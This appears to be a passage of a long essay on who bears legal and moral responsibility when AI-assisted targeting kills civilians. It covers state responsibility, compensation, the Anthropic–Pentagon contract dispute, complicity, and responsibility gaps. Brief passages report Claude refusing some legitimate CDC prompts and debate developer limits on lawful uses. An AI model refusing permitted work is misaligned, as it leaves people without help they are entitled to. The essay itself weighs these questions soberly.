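The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a warring state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case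 demands". The United States never ratified the protocol, but it is a party to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which contains nearly the same rule.

### Attribution when a model advises

*State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2022) argues that attribution still depends on human conduct. An officer who must approve recommendations faster than anyone could assess them may have so little control that the approval is a weak basis for attribution. Boutin would then rely on the decision to adopt and deploy the system, which other officials made on the state's behalf. On either basis, the state is responsible for the breach. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) also finds that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique problem for state responsibility.

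When software only advises, Boutin's concern hardly affects whether the state is responsible, because an officer still orders the attack and a crew still drops the bomb. But it does affect what an inquiry should examine. If a government says its colonel had no real control over the list, the inquiry should shift its focus from the colonel's fifty seconds at the screen to the meeting where officials chose the software.

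Violations are much harder to attribute to a state when it has given its targeting tool to a militia. An article in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal on humanitarian aid, compares two tests. In a 1986 case about Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, required proof that the state had "directed or enforced" the violations themselves. The Yugoslavia tribunal later required only that the state have overall control of the group. The article argues for the second test because opaque software makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

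### When a mistaken strike breaks no rule

In another version of the warehouse case, a drone photographs rockets in the yard on the afternoon before the strike. The armed group leaves after dark, the carpenters arrive at dawn, and the bomb falls an hour later. If a second look wasn't feasible, the state has probably breached no obligation and so owes nothing, on Boutin's account too. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, finds this result troubling, and the carpenters' families have lost as much as they would have in a careless strike.

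A state might still have to pay if the war itself was illegal. In *Frameworks for Accountability*, Abraham discusses Adil Haque's suggestion that Russia could owe reparation for all the damage it directly causes in combat in Ukraine, including damage from attacks that comply with the law of armed conflict. Haque relies on a 2022 ICJ judgment about Uganda's war in Congo. Abraham thinks the judgment supports this only for occupied territory and leaves the law elsewhere unclear.

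### A flaw in the state's own records or tools

Sometimes each officer does everything feasible, but the state as a whole could have done more. The informant's report about the quarry was in the headquarters' own archive, and the 2019 note about the Minab school was in an American intelligence tool. Read narrowly, Article 57 covers only the information that the people planning or deciding on the attack could have found.

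For state responsibility, the broader reading of what the state knew is better, because the archive, the search software and the analysts all belong to the same state. Under a narrower reading, a government could reduce its liability by spreading its records across offices that don't share databases. The broad reading needs a limit, since no government can connect every document it holds. A reasonable test is whether a competently organized force would have linked the record to the target. Such a force would have linked a note about a building already on its target list, but might not have linked a passing remark in an unrelated phone call.

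Boutin argues that a state can be responsible for a faulty tool before anyone uses it in an attack. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them, which Boutin takes to include designing AI systems that can comply, testing those they buy, and asking suppliers for the necessary information. Secrecy, technical complexity and wilful blindness are no excuse. A ministry that installed a summarizing model without checking whether it left out crucial reports could therefore be in breach even if no strike had gone wrong. After a bad strike, an analyst might be excused because the tool seemed reliable, but the ministry would have to explain why it seemed reliable.

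This argument is persuasive, but the general duty it rests on doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A government that had run 300 test folders without finding an omission would have a decent defence, unlike one that had run none. A breach at the time of purchase also causes no loss to compensate. The state would mainly have to stop using the tool or repair it, because a state responsible for a continuing breach must end it and, where appropriate, guarantee that it will not happen again. After a strike like the one on Minab, such a guarantee could include linking the databases, which compensation alone would not achieve.

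### Allies who share targets

A NATO country that uses Maven may receive an ally's model-written target list without the reports it was based on. The country that attacks must still verify the targets, whoever nominated them. If it can't see any evidence for a target, it should ask the ally for some or gather its own.

The country that supplied the list may share responsibility under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Article 16 applies to a state that aids another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful had it acted itself. Suppose a government sends an ally a list of 200 possible rocket stores, marked as unverified. The ally bombs them all without checking and hits nine homes. The first government may not have known that the ally would skip the checks. If it learns about the homes and sends a second list anyway, it can no longer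 use that defence. Boutin likewise says that recurrent targeting mistakes could make the assisting state aware of the wrong.

The Geneva duty to ensure respect arguably extends to what a government should have known. If so, a government couldn't protect itself by not reading its ally's casualty reports. Boutin also applies the Arms Trade Treaty to military AI that can be used in weapon systems. The treaty forbids members to authorize a transfer if they know the buyer would use the items for war crimes. But a stand-alone chatbot that summarizes reports would be hard to classify as a weapon or a component of one.

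### Claims, suits and payments

The carpenters' families generally have no claim of their own under these rules. Reisman calls compensation in the law of armed conflict "depersonalized" because the state, not the injured person, is the claimant. The families' government may drop the case for political reasons, or win it and decide how to distribute the money.

Such a claim can yield compensation. Congo sued Uganda in 1999, and in 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for harm to people, property and the environment. The court did not state how it calculated the total. One judge wrote that the sums seemed "snatched from thin air", as Abraham recounts.

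The court's rules of proof could help a claimant after an AI-assisted strike. A claimant normally has to prove the facts it alleges, but the court can shift that burden to the side better placed to establish them. Iran can document the ruins in Minab, but the United States has the target folder and any logs. The court could therefore require the United States to show what its officers checked, and a failure to keep records would then weaken its case.

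The International Court of Justice could hear a case by Iran against the United States only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. In 2018 it announced that it was ending a treaty that Iran had relied on in its case over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. That case ended in 1996 with a settlement of $61.8 million for the victims' families, and the United States never admitted fault.

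Lawsuits in national courts seldom work either. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) says states have "near blanket immunity" from suits over wartime losses. It argues that legal doctrine does not require this immunity and that the policy reasons behind it are inadequate. Courts in the victims' own country are also constrained by the immunity of foreign states. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

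Many families can therefore hope only for a voluntary payment. In *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*, Smart describes the American compensation system as the most extensive remedy for civilian victims, but it has a "combat exclusion". The military can also make condolence payments at its discretion. Between 2001 and early 2007, the United States paid about $32 million to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq. Such a payment can matter a great deal to a family that has lost its income, but the family has no right to it. The government also doesn't have to explain the strike, so the payment falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense.

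### Paying for harm without proof of fault

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes requiring states to pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in war. A tort is a civil wrong, such as causing an injury, for which domestic law requires payment. Domestic law can already make the owner of a reservoir pay for a flood even if building the reservoir was legal.

In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) leaves open whether states should be strictly liable or only have to show reasonable care. Strict liability would suit AI-assisted strikes because the evidence of fault is usually secret. The carpenters' families would have to prove that the state's bomb killed their relatives, but not what the model omitted or who failed to open the originals. Crootof also discusses possible defences and remedies.

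The scheme is also meant to give states a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a state must pay $200,000 per death, so the strike on the workshop costs it $1.4 million. Spending half an hour reading the original reports for each target on a list of 1,000 would take 500 hours, or $50,000 at $100 an hour. The reading would pay for itself if it prevented one such strike in every 28 lists. But a Tomahawk missile costs roughly $2 million, so a smaller bill for the deaths may not deter a government willing to fire one. According to Abraham, Crootof also doubts that the scheme would directly make states more careful.

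Abraham's main criticism is that peacetime accidents are a poor model for war, because the law permits some injuries in war, while in peacetime people may not injure one another without consent or authority. Under Crootof's scheme, the same deaths could be both lawful collateral damage and a wrong that requires reparation. Abraham would require states to pay only for violations of the law of war, and would leave claims to states.

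The contradiction largely disappears if the money compensates a loss without condemning the attack, as in the Vincennes settlement. Abraham's other complaint is harder to answer, because Crootof does not settle whether victims or their governments would bring the claims. If governments did, politics could again decide which families were paid. Paying without proof of fault might also make it easier to close a case. A government could pay the carpenters' families $1.4 million without investigating why the search had missed the informant's report, so the scheme would also have to require an inquiry.

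A single state could start compensating civilians without waiting for a treaty. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* proposes that states compensate any civilian their operations harm, under a plan modelled on an American programme from the Second World War that still covers private military contractors injured or killed by the hazards of war. Boutin points out that an international rule of strict liability for military AI, by contrast, would require states to adopt new law.

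### What states have agreed at the UN

States have adopted no binding rules specifically on military AI. On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 79/239, which affirms that the law of armed conflict applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. Khachatryan notes in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that it also calls for safeguards to keep human judgment central, but that resolutions alone do not restrain machines. Such resolutions are recommendations, but the law of armed conflict was already binding, so a state that ignores its rules on precautions breaches it regardless of the resolution.

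A year later the assembly adopted Resolution 80/58, which set up three days of informal talks. The vote was 167 to five, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. Iran abstained. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend the talks in Geneva in June. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measure. Participants broadly agreed that more consultations would be useful but reached no other consensus. The talks had to produce a factual summary, written by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) for the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

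Blanchard and Bruun say states could add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. The June talks could become the separate process. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says the June talks might lead to a more permanent forum but predicts difficulty because the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

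Adding decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons would not produce binding rules soon. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states had extended the talks for two more years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

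## The responsibility of companies

The carpenters' families might also blame the companies whose software produced the summary. In an arrangement like the one behind the Maven Smart System, a developer such as Anthropic trains the model, an integrator such as Palantir connects it to the military's systems, and the armed force owns the data. Any of the three could have caused a false sentence about the warehouse, and each can see only part of what happened.

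### What each party can see and change

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what staff ask it. The military version, Claude Gov, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitoring software cannot intervene. Most of this comes from one Anthropic executive's declaration, which the government did not rebut.

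A deployed model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

In the warehouse case, the division would probably look like this:

| Party | Can know | Can change | Cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, and the results of its own tests | The next version | The prompts, the reports and the running model |
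| Integrator | How the platform searches the archive and displays the results | The search, the standing instructions and the warnings on the screen | The model's training |
| Armed force | The reports, the prompts, the edits and the approvals | The data, the staffing and the tasks it gives the model | The model's training |

It is not publicly known how much Palantir's staff can see on a classified network. An audit trail would show whether the search or the model had dropped the quarry report, and therefore whether to question the integrator or the developer first. At Minab, the wrong entry was the government's, as Palantir pointed out.

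### A question about a raid

Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, so it has to ask or read the news. It apparently asked after the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But according to press reports that Anthropic itself submitted to the court, it had raised concerns about the raid with Palantir, although it had told Axios that it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

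The executive may have been asking whether Claude could do the task reliably, whether the raid was lawful, or something else. The record in the California case doesn't show which. It contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the use of Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

A manufacturer that hears its brakes were on a crashed lorry will normally ask what happened, if only to find out whether other lorries are in danger. A developer that can't ask about a strike or raid its model informed may never learn that the model leaves out crucial reports. But a commander in the middle of a campaign could easily take such a question as the first step towards withdrawing the product.

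### Contract terms as a form of accountability

A usage policy is the part of a contract that limits what a customer may do with a model. In Bovens's terms, the policy makes the customer an actor and the company a forum, which can ask whether the customer kept to the terms and can end the contract if not. On a classified network, the company can still end the contract but lacks the evidence to tell whether the customer broke the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's military policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce through technology. Such a policy probably works mainly through the customer's own lawyers, who tell staff what terms the department has agreed to.

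A contract can also make the company accountable to the government. It could require the company to disclose how often its model omits important reports, keep old versions of the model, and help investigators rerun them. A contract that allows any lawful use could still include these terms. The carpenters' families probably could not enforce them, because they are not parties to the contract.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

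By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

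That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which treats a company as a danger to national security, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which treats a company as essential to national security and can compel it to supply the government. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed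 the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here," and was still sending Amodei draft contract language.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin saw no reason to expect sabotage from a supplier that had argued openly about contract terms. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon could still choose another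 vendor.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the government. The case concerned a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this didn't require a bad motive. It was also unpersuaded by Anthropic's lack of access to running models, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" required deception, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

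The courts' accounts of the technology are compatible, because a developer has no control over a model already in use but a great deal of influence over the next version. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, so the developer almost always has that influence. Testing each version before installation is the obvious safeguard, and Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why it would be insufficient. The courts disagree about free speech. The D.C. majority found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

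Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

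Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's terms. Trump's June memorandum on AI orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, and allows few waivers, according to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026). *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), quotes the memorandum's test for this, a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. A supplier could reasonably wonder whether asking about several operations would count as such a pattern. Neither court decided who should be held accountable for a strike that relied on a faulty model.

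### What other companies accepted

Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed by February to give military users models without many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI announced a further deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. In describing the deal, OpenAI listed limits similar to Anthropic's and said it would run its own safety software. But the contract language it released allowed the military to use the models for all lawful purposes. It barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. That limit changes if the policy changes, and Trump has since ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to employees.

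The Pentagon has not published its contracts with the eight vendors it has cleared for its most secret networks. Hegseth's order covers every AI contract, so the vendors have presumably accepted some version of the clause.

### Who should decide what a model is for

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a software company. That is a good reason for elected governments to decide which lawful operations to carry out. Company limits can also cause practical problems. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time for exceptions to its limits. Nobody facing a missile attack could wait for that call. Safety training can also block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some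 of its prompts. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. If each of the eight vendors set its own limits, a headquarters that used all their models would have to follow eight sets of rules.

The Pentagon says it doesn't want the uses that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, or in using AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objects to a company setting the limit. Congress could set one instead, which would apply regardless of vendor. The Senate committee's draft described by Liang would set one for autonomous weapons.

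Anthropic's case starts from a developer's knowledge of its product. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the company's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in conducting operations. A crane manufacturer similarly states a maximum load without vetoing what the customer builds. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful simply because legislators had never considered it.

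The crane comparison works well for autonomous weapons because tests can show whether a model reliably distinguishes a rocket truck from a delivery van. The developer should drop its limit once a model passes. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That unpredictability may justify distrusting a supplier, but it also supports listening when the supplier says the product isn't ready.

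The comparison is weaker for surveillance. How closely a government may watch its citizens is mainly a political question, on which a developer has no special authority, though it can still decline to take part. The most defensible arrangement lets governments choose among lawful uses and lets developers refuse a sale, but requires developers to disclose known faults to any buyer. This becomes difficult if a government has no substitute for the model it depends on, which is less likely with eight vendors.

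### Limits that leave decision support untouched

Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have protected the carpenters. A commander approved the strike, so it wasn't autonomous warfare, and the policy permitted analyzing foreign intelligence. Anthropic and the military spent months arguing about autonomous weapons while the military was already using Claude in operations that people directed.

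Critics of such limits can argue that Anthropic's reason for refusing autonomous weapons also applies to target summaries. The company refused because Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which mistakes are so grave, but a mistake in a target summary can be just as grave if the reviewer spends 20 seconds on it. Anthropic could reply that a reviewer can at least catch the error, and that a developer that prohibited intelligence summaries would have little left to offer a headquarters.

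A contract could set conditions on the tool's use instead of banning it or leaving it unlimited. It could require each sentence the tool writes to link to the report behind it. It could also bar use for targeting until the tool has been tested for how often it omits crucial reports. The developer still couldn't see whether analysts opened the links, but the integrator could build them and the force could verify that they worked.

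### Complicity in a war crime

Complicity is criminal liability for helping with somebody else's crime. The International Criminal Court can try only people, so a prosecutor there would have to charge executives or engineers. Some countries' courts can also convict companies.

In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, the poison gas used at Auschwitz. It convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, after a trial that focused on whether they knew the SS was killing people with the gas. It acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn, who had no influence over the deliveries. By the same reasoning, an engineer who tests summaries at a language model company would be a much less likely defendant than the executive who decides whether to keep supplying an army.

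Courts have since disagreed about whether knowledge is enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted helpers who knew that their acts assisted a crime, if the help had a substantial effect. The Rome Statute requires that a helper act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, although knowledge can suffice for someone who contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose. In 2009 an American appeals court applied a purpose test to Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company. Sudanese forces had used airstrips at its oil project for attacks on civilians, but the judges found no evidence that Talisman had wanted the attacks. In 2021 France's Court of Cassation held that knowledge was enough and let a case proceed against the cement company Lafarge over crimes against humanity in Syria.

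A general-purpose model raises a further problem because the same army may use it for fuel reports, lawful strikes and crimes. In 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's former chief of staff, because it found that he had not specifically directed his aid to the Bosnian Serb army towards its crimes. The tribunal rejected this requirement of specific direction the following year.

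Like command responsibility, complicity requires a crime by somebody else, so the developer's executives would probably not be liable for an honest mistake at the headquarters either. They would face far greater legal risk if they knew an army was deliberately bombing homes but kept supplying a model to choose the next ones.

### Civil suits in the United States

American law protects military contractors from some civil claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter sued its manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outward. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

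A language model fits this test badly because nobody can specify precisely how it will summarize thirty reports, and the developer, rather than the government, makes most of the design choices for a general-purpose model. A court might still treat the Pentagon's testing and approval as acceptance of the design. Under the condition about warnings, a developer that had reported its model's omissions would have a better defence than one that had kept quiet about them.

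Another doctrine comes from a law in which Congress barred claims against the government arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. Courts have extended some of this protection to contractors. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, victims' families sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed the claims, reasoning that in wartime the law imposes no duty of reasonable care towards people the military targets with authorized force, even when it mistakes civilians for enemies. The carpenters' families would face the same argument.

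A company has less legal protection when it acts on its own. In *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026), the Supreme Court let a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber in Afghanistan pursue a claim that a contractor had failed to supervise the bomber, because the military had not ordered or authorized the contractor's conduct. A developer that delivered a different model from the one the Pentagon had tested would likewise struggle to use the Pentagon's decisions as a defense.

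### What the families would have to prove

Even if a court let the case go ahead, the carpenters' families would probably have to prove four things against the developer:

- The model received the informant's report and left it out.
- The commander would probably have stopped the strike if the summary had mentioned it.
- The developer knew, or should have known, that its model made such omissions often enough to matter.
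- The developer failed to warn the Pentagon, which had not already found the fault in its own tests.

The armed force's logs would contain the evidence for the first point and some of the evidence for the second. The developer's test results would be crucial for the third. If those tests had shown omissions in 5 percent of summaries and the company had hidden the result, the families would have a serious claim. A prosecutor would also have to prove that somebody at the headquarters committed a war crime and that a particular executive knew about it or, under the stricter test, meant to help.

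The claim against the developer fails at the first point if the search never gave the model the quarry report. The families would then have a better case against the integrator, if it had designed the search. The integrator could answer that the military had tested and approved the search and had chosen the words the analyst typed.

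## The argument that nobody is responsible

A developer, an integrator, an analyst and a commander can each have a good excuse for the same death. Some philosophers conclude that AI can leave a responsibility gap, in which it would be fitting to hold someone responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. They mean moral responsibility, mostly blame, so a gap could remain even after a state had paid compensation.

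In an invented raid, soldiers went to a house at night to arrest a bomb-maker, and the charge they used to blow open the door killed a teacher behind it. A language model had summarized 400 reports and placed the bomb-maker in that house, but it left out a landlord's message that the bomb-maker had moved away in the spring. The force had tested the model on 3,000 files, each containing one crucial report, and the model had never missed one. The officer who approved the raid spent an hour on the file and read all eleven reports the summary cited, and they supported the summary. The bomb-maker was due to leave the country in the morning, so the officer couldn't wait.

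The argument that nobody is to blame for the teacher's death has five premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they could have known that it would result from what they did, and had control over whether it happened.
2. Nobody in particular could have foreseen the model's error.
3. The officer who approved the raid had no real chance to detect the error.
4. The model cannot itself deserve blame.
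5. The teacher's death calls for somebody to blame.

If all five are true, nobody is to blame for a harm that calls for blame. The argument works by elimination, so it fails if it leaves out even one person who deserves blame.

### From autonomous weapons to advice

The argument goes back to Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. Matthias wrote that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be responsible for it. Society could either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. A deployed language model does not keep learning as those machines do, so a force can test the exact version it will use, though it still can't predict what the model will write about a particular file.

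In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers that it might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict. It would be unfair to blame the commander for a choice the weapon made, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

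Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for the time being. But he saw a version of the same problem in fighter aircraft whose software marks other planes as friend or foe. He asked whether a pilot who destroys the wrong plane because of a false marking is still responsible, and left the question open. The officer who relied on the summary is in a similar position, but has an hour to decide instead of seconds.

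When a person makes the final decision, the argument depends more on what that person knew than on what they controlled. The officer had complete control over whether the soldiers raided the house but did not know that the bomb-maker had left. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The raid seems to involve an epistemic gap.

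### An error that someone could expect

The second premise is true of this omission but not of omissions in general. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019) argues that anyone can foresee that an autonomous weapon will sometimes misidentify its target. Armed forces test such systems and tell commanders how often they fail. People whose decisions endanger others also have a duty to look further ahead.

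An error is also more foreseeable to someone responsible for more files. Suppose the model omits a crucial report from one file in 1,000, which is about the highest plausible rate given the test results. The officer approving a single raid faces a 0.1 percent chance of an omission, while the official who put the model into service for 1,000 files faces a 63 percent chance of at least one. That official can foresee that an omission is likely, even without knowing which file it will affect.

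Sparrow accepts similar reasoning for simpler weapons. Officers who order artillery fire know that a shell may land off target, and they are responsible if it does. He also says that people who know a system's limits and use it anyway assume responsibility for its mistakes. He thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a machine really chooses its own targets. A model that summarizes reports does not choose whom to attack, so the comparison fits decision support better than the weapons Sparrow had in mind.

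A defender of the argument could reply that accepting a general risk is different from controlling this particular death, and Himmelreich agrees. By his definition, a person controls an outcome if it would occur in every relevantly similar situation where they gave an order and in none where they didn't. The official did not control whether soldiers went to the teacher's house, but did control whether the model's omissions put anyone at risk. Himmelreich gives the similar example of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer is obviously responsible, despite having no control over which victim dies.

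The killer, however, knows that somebody will die, while the official hopes that nobody will. Himmelreich's example of a mountain rescue is therefore more useful. A commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander must explain why the risk was worth taking, and perhaps apologize, but deserves blame only if the decision was careless or reckless. If analysts working without the model would have missed a crucial report in ten files out of 1,000, the official who introduced it made raids safer and deserves no blame. In his reply, Himmelreich therefore identifies someone who must answer for the teacher's death, but he doesn't show that anyone is to blame for it.

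### The officer's chance to catch the error

The third premise is true of the raid. Reading all 400 reports at three minutes each would have taken 20 hours, and the bomb-maker would have been gone.

In other cases the premise would be true only because a superior had denied the officer the time, evidence or authority needed for a real review. The superior might then be to blame, which would undermine the argument's conclusion. Königs (2022) makes the point more generally in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, arguing that no gap can plausibly arise where somebody's negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks. If it injures bystanders, the engineer is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was.

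Königs challenges people who believe in responsibility gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if a conventional machine had caused the harm, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous. The raid is not an example, since a careful officer who raided the wrong house because of a misprinted map would be just as blameless.

His condition also limits how far leaders can use the argument as an excuse. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that confidence scores and procedural checks can serve as a "moral car wash", which lets leaders experience violence as technically authorized instead of as their own act. A general could take the same comfort from talk of a responsibility gap, but would be entitled to it only after showing that the testing, staffing and deadlines were reasonable.

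### Blaming the model

Almost nobody wants to hold a language model itself responsible. Sparrow argues that it makes sense to blame something only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering that others would take seriously. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices to escape their commanders' control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

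The philosopher Daniel Tigard has suggested that people could sanction an AI system by restricting its tasks or rewriting its faulty parts. A force should do both after the raid, since that might save the next household. But these are repairs, and the teacher's family would not accept a new version of the software as an answer, so the fourth premise still holds.

### Whether every such death needs a culprit

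The fifth premise is the easiest to doubt, because people sometimes die in accidents for which nobody is to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, two other philosophers, compare AI weapons to a bridge. Engineers must build it to a reasonable standard of reliability, called a tolerance level. If they do, and a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. By the same reasoning, the teacher's death was an accident if the model met a reasonable standard and the staff used it properly.

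A tolerance level is harder to justify in war. The people who use a bridge usually have some say, through their government, in how safe it must be, but the teacher had none in how many omissions the force would accept. An armed force that sets the acceptable error rate for raids on other people's homes has an interest in a lenient one, so outsiders should at least be able to see the figure.

Himmelreich's definition of a gap suggests that we can tell gaps from accidents by asking whether a person would be responsible for doing what the machine did. Most people would probably excuse a conscientious analyst who missed one message among 400, but not one who missed it while watching football. Königs objects that the answer depends entirely on which person one imagines. He seems right, and the model has no equivalent of that distraction, so this question can't show whether the raid left a gap.

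Sparrow bases his demand for responsibility on respect. He writes that we treat enemies "like vermin" if nobody is responsible for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Königs replies that governments can show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and that sparing civilians matters more than sending a message. His second point is strong, but the teacher's family would not learn from a monument why soldiers came to the house. Even an official who had done nothing wrong would come closer to what Sparrow wants by explaining what the force believed, why it relied on the model and what it had changed.

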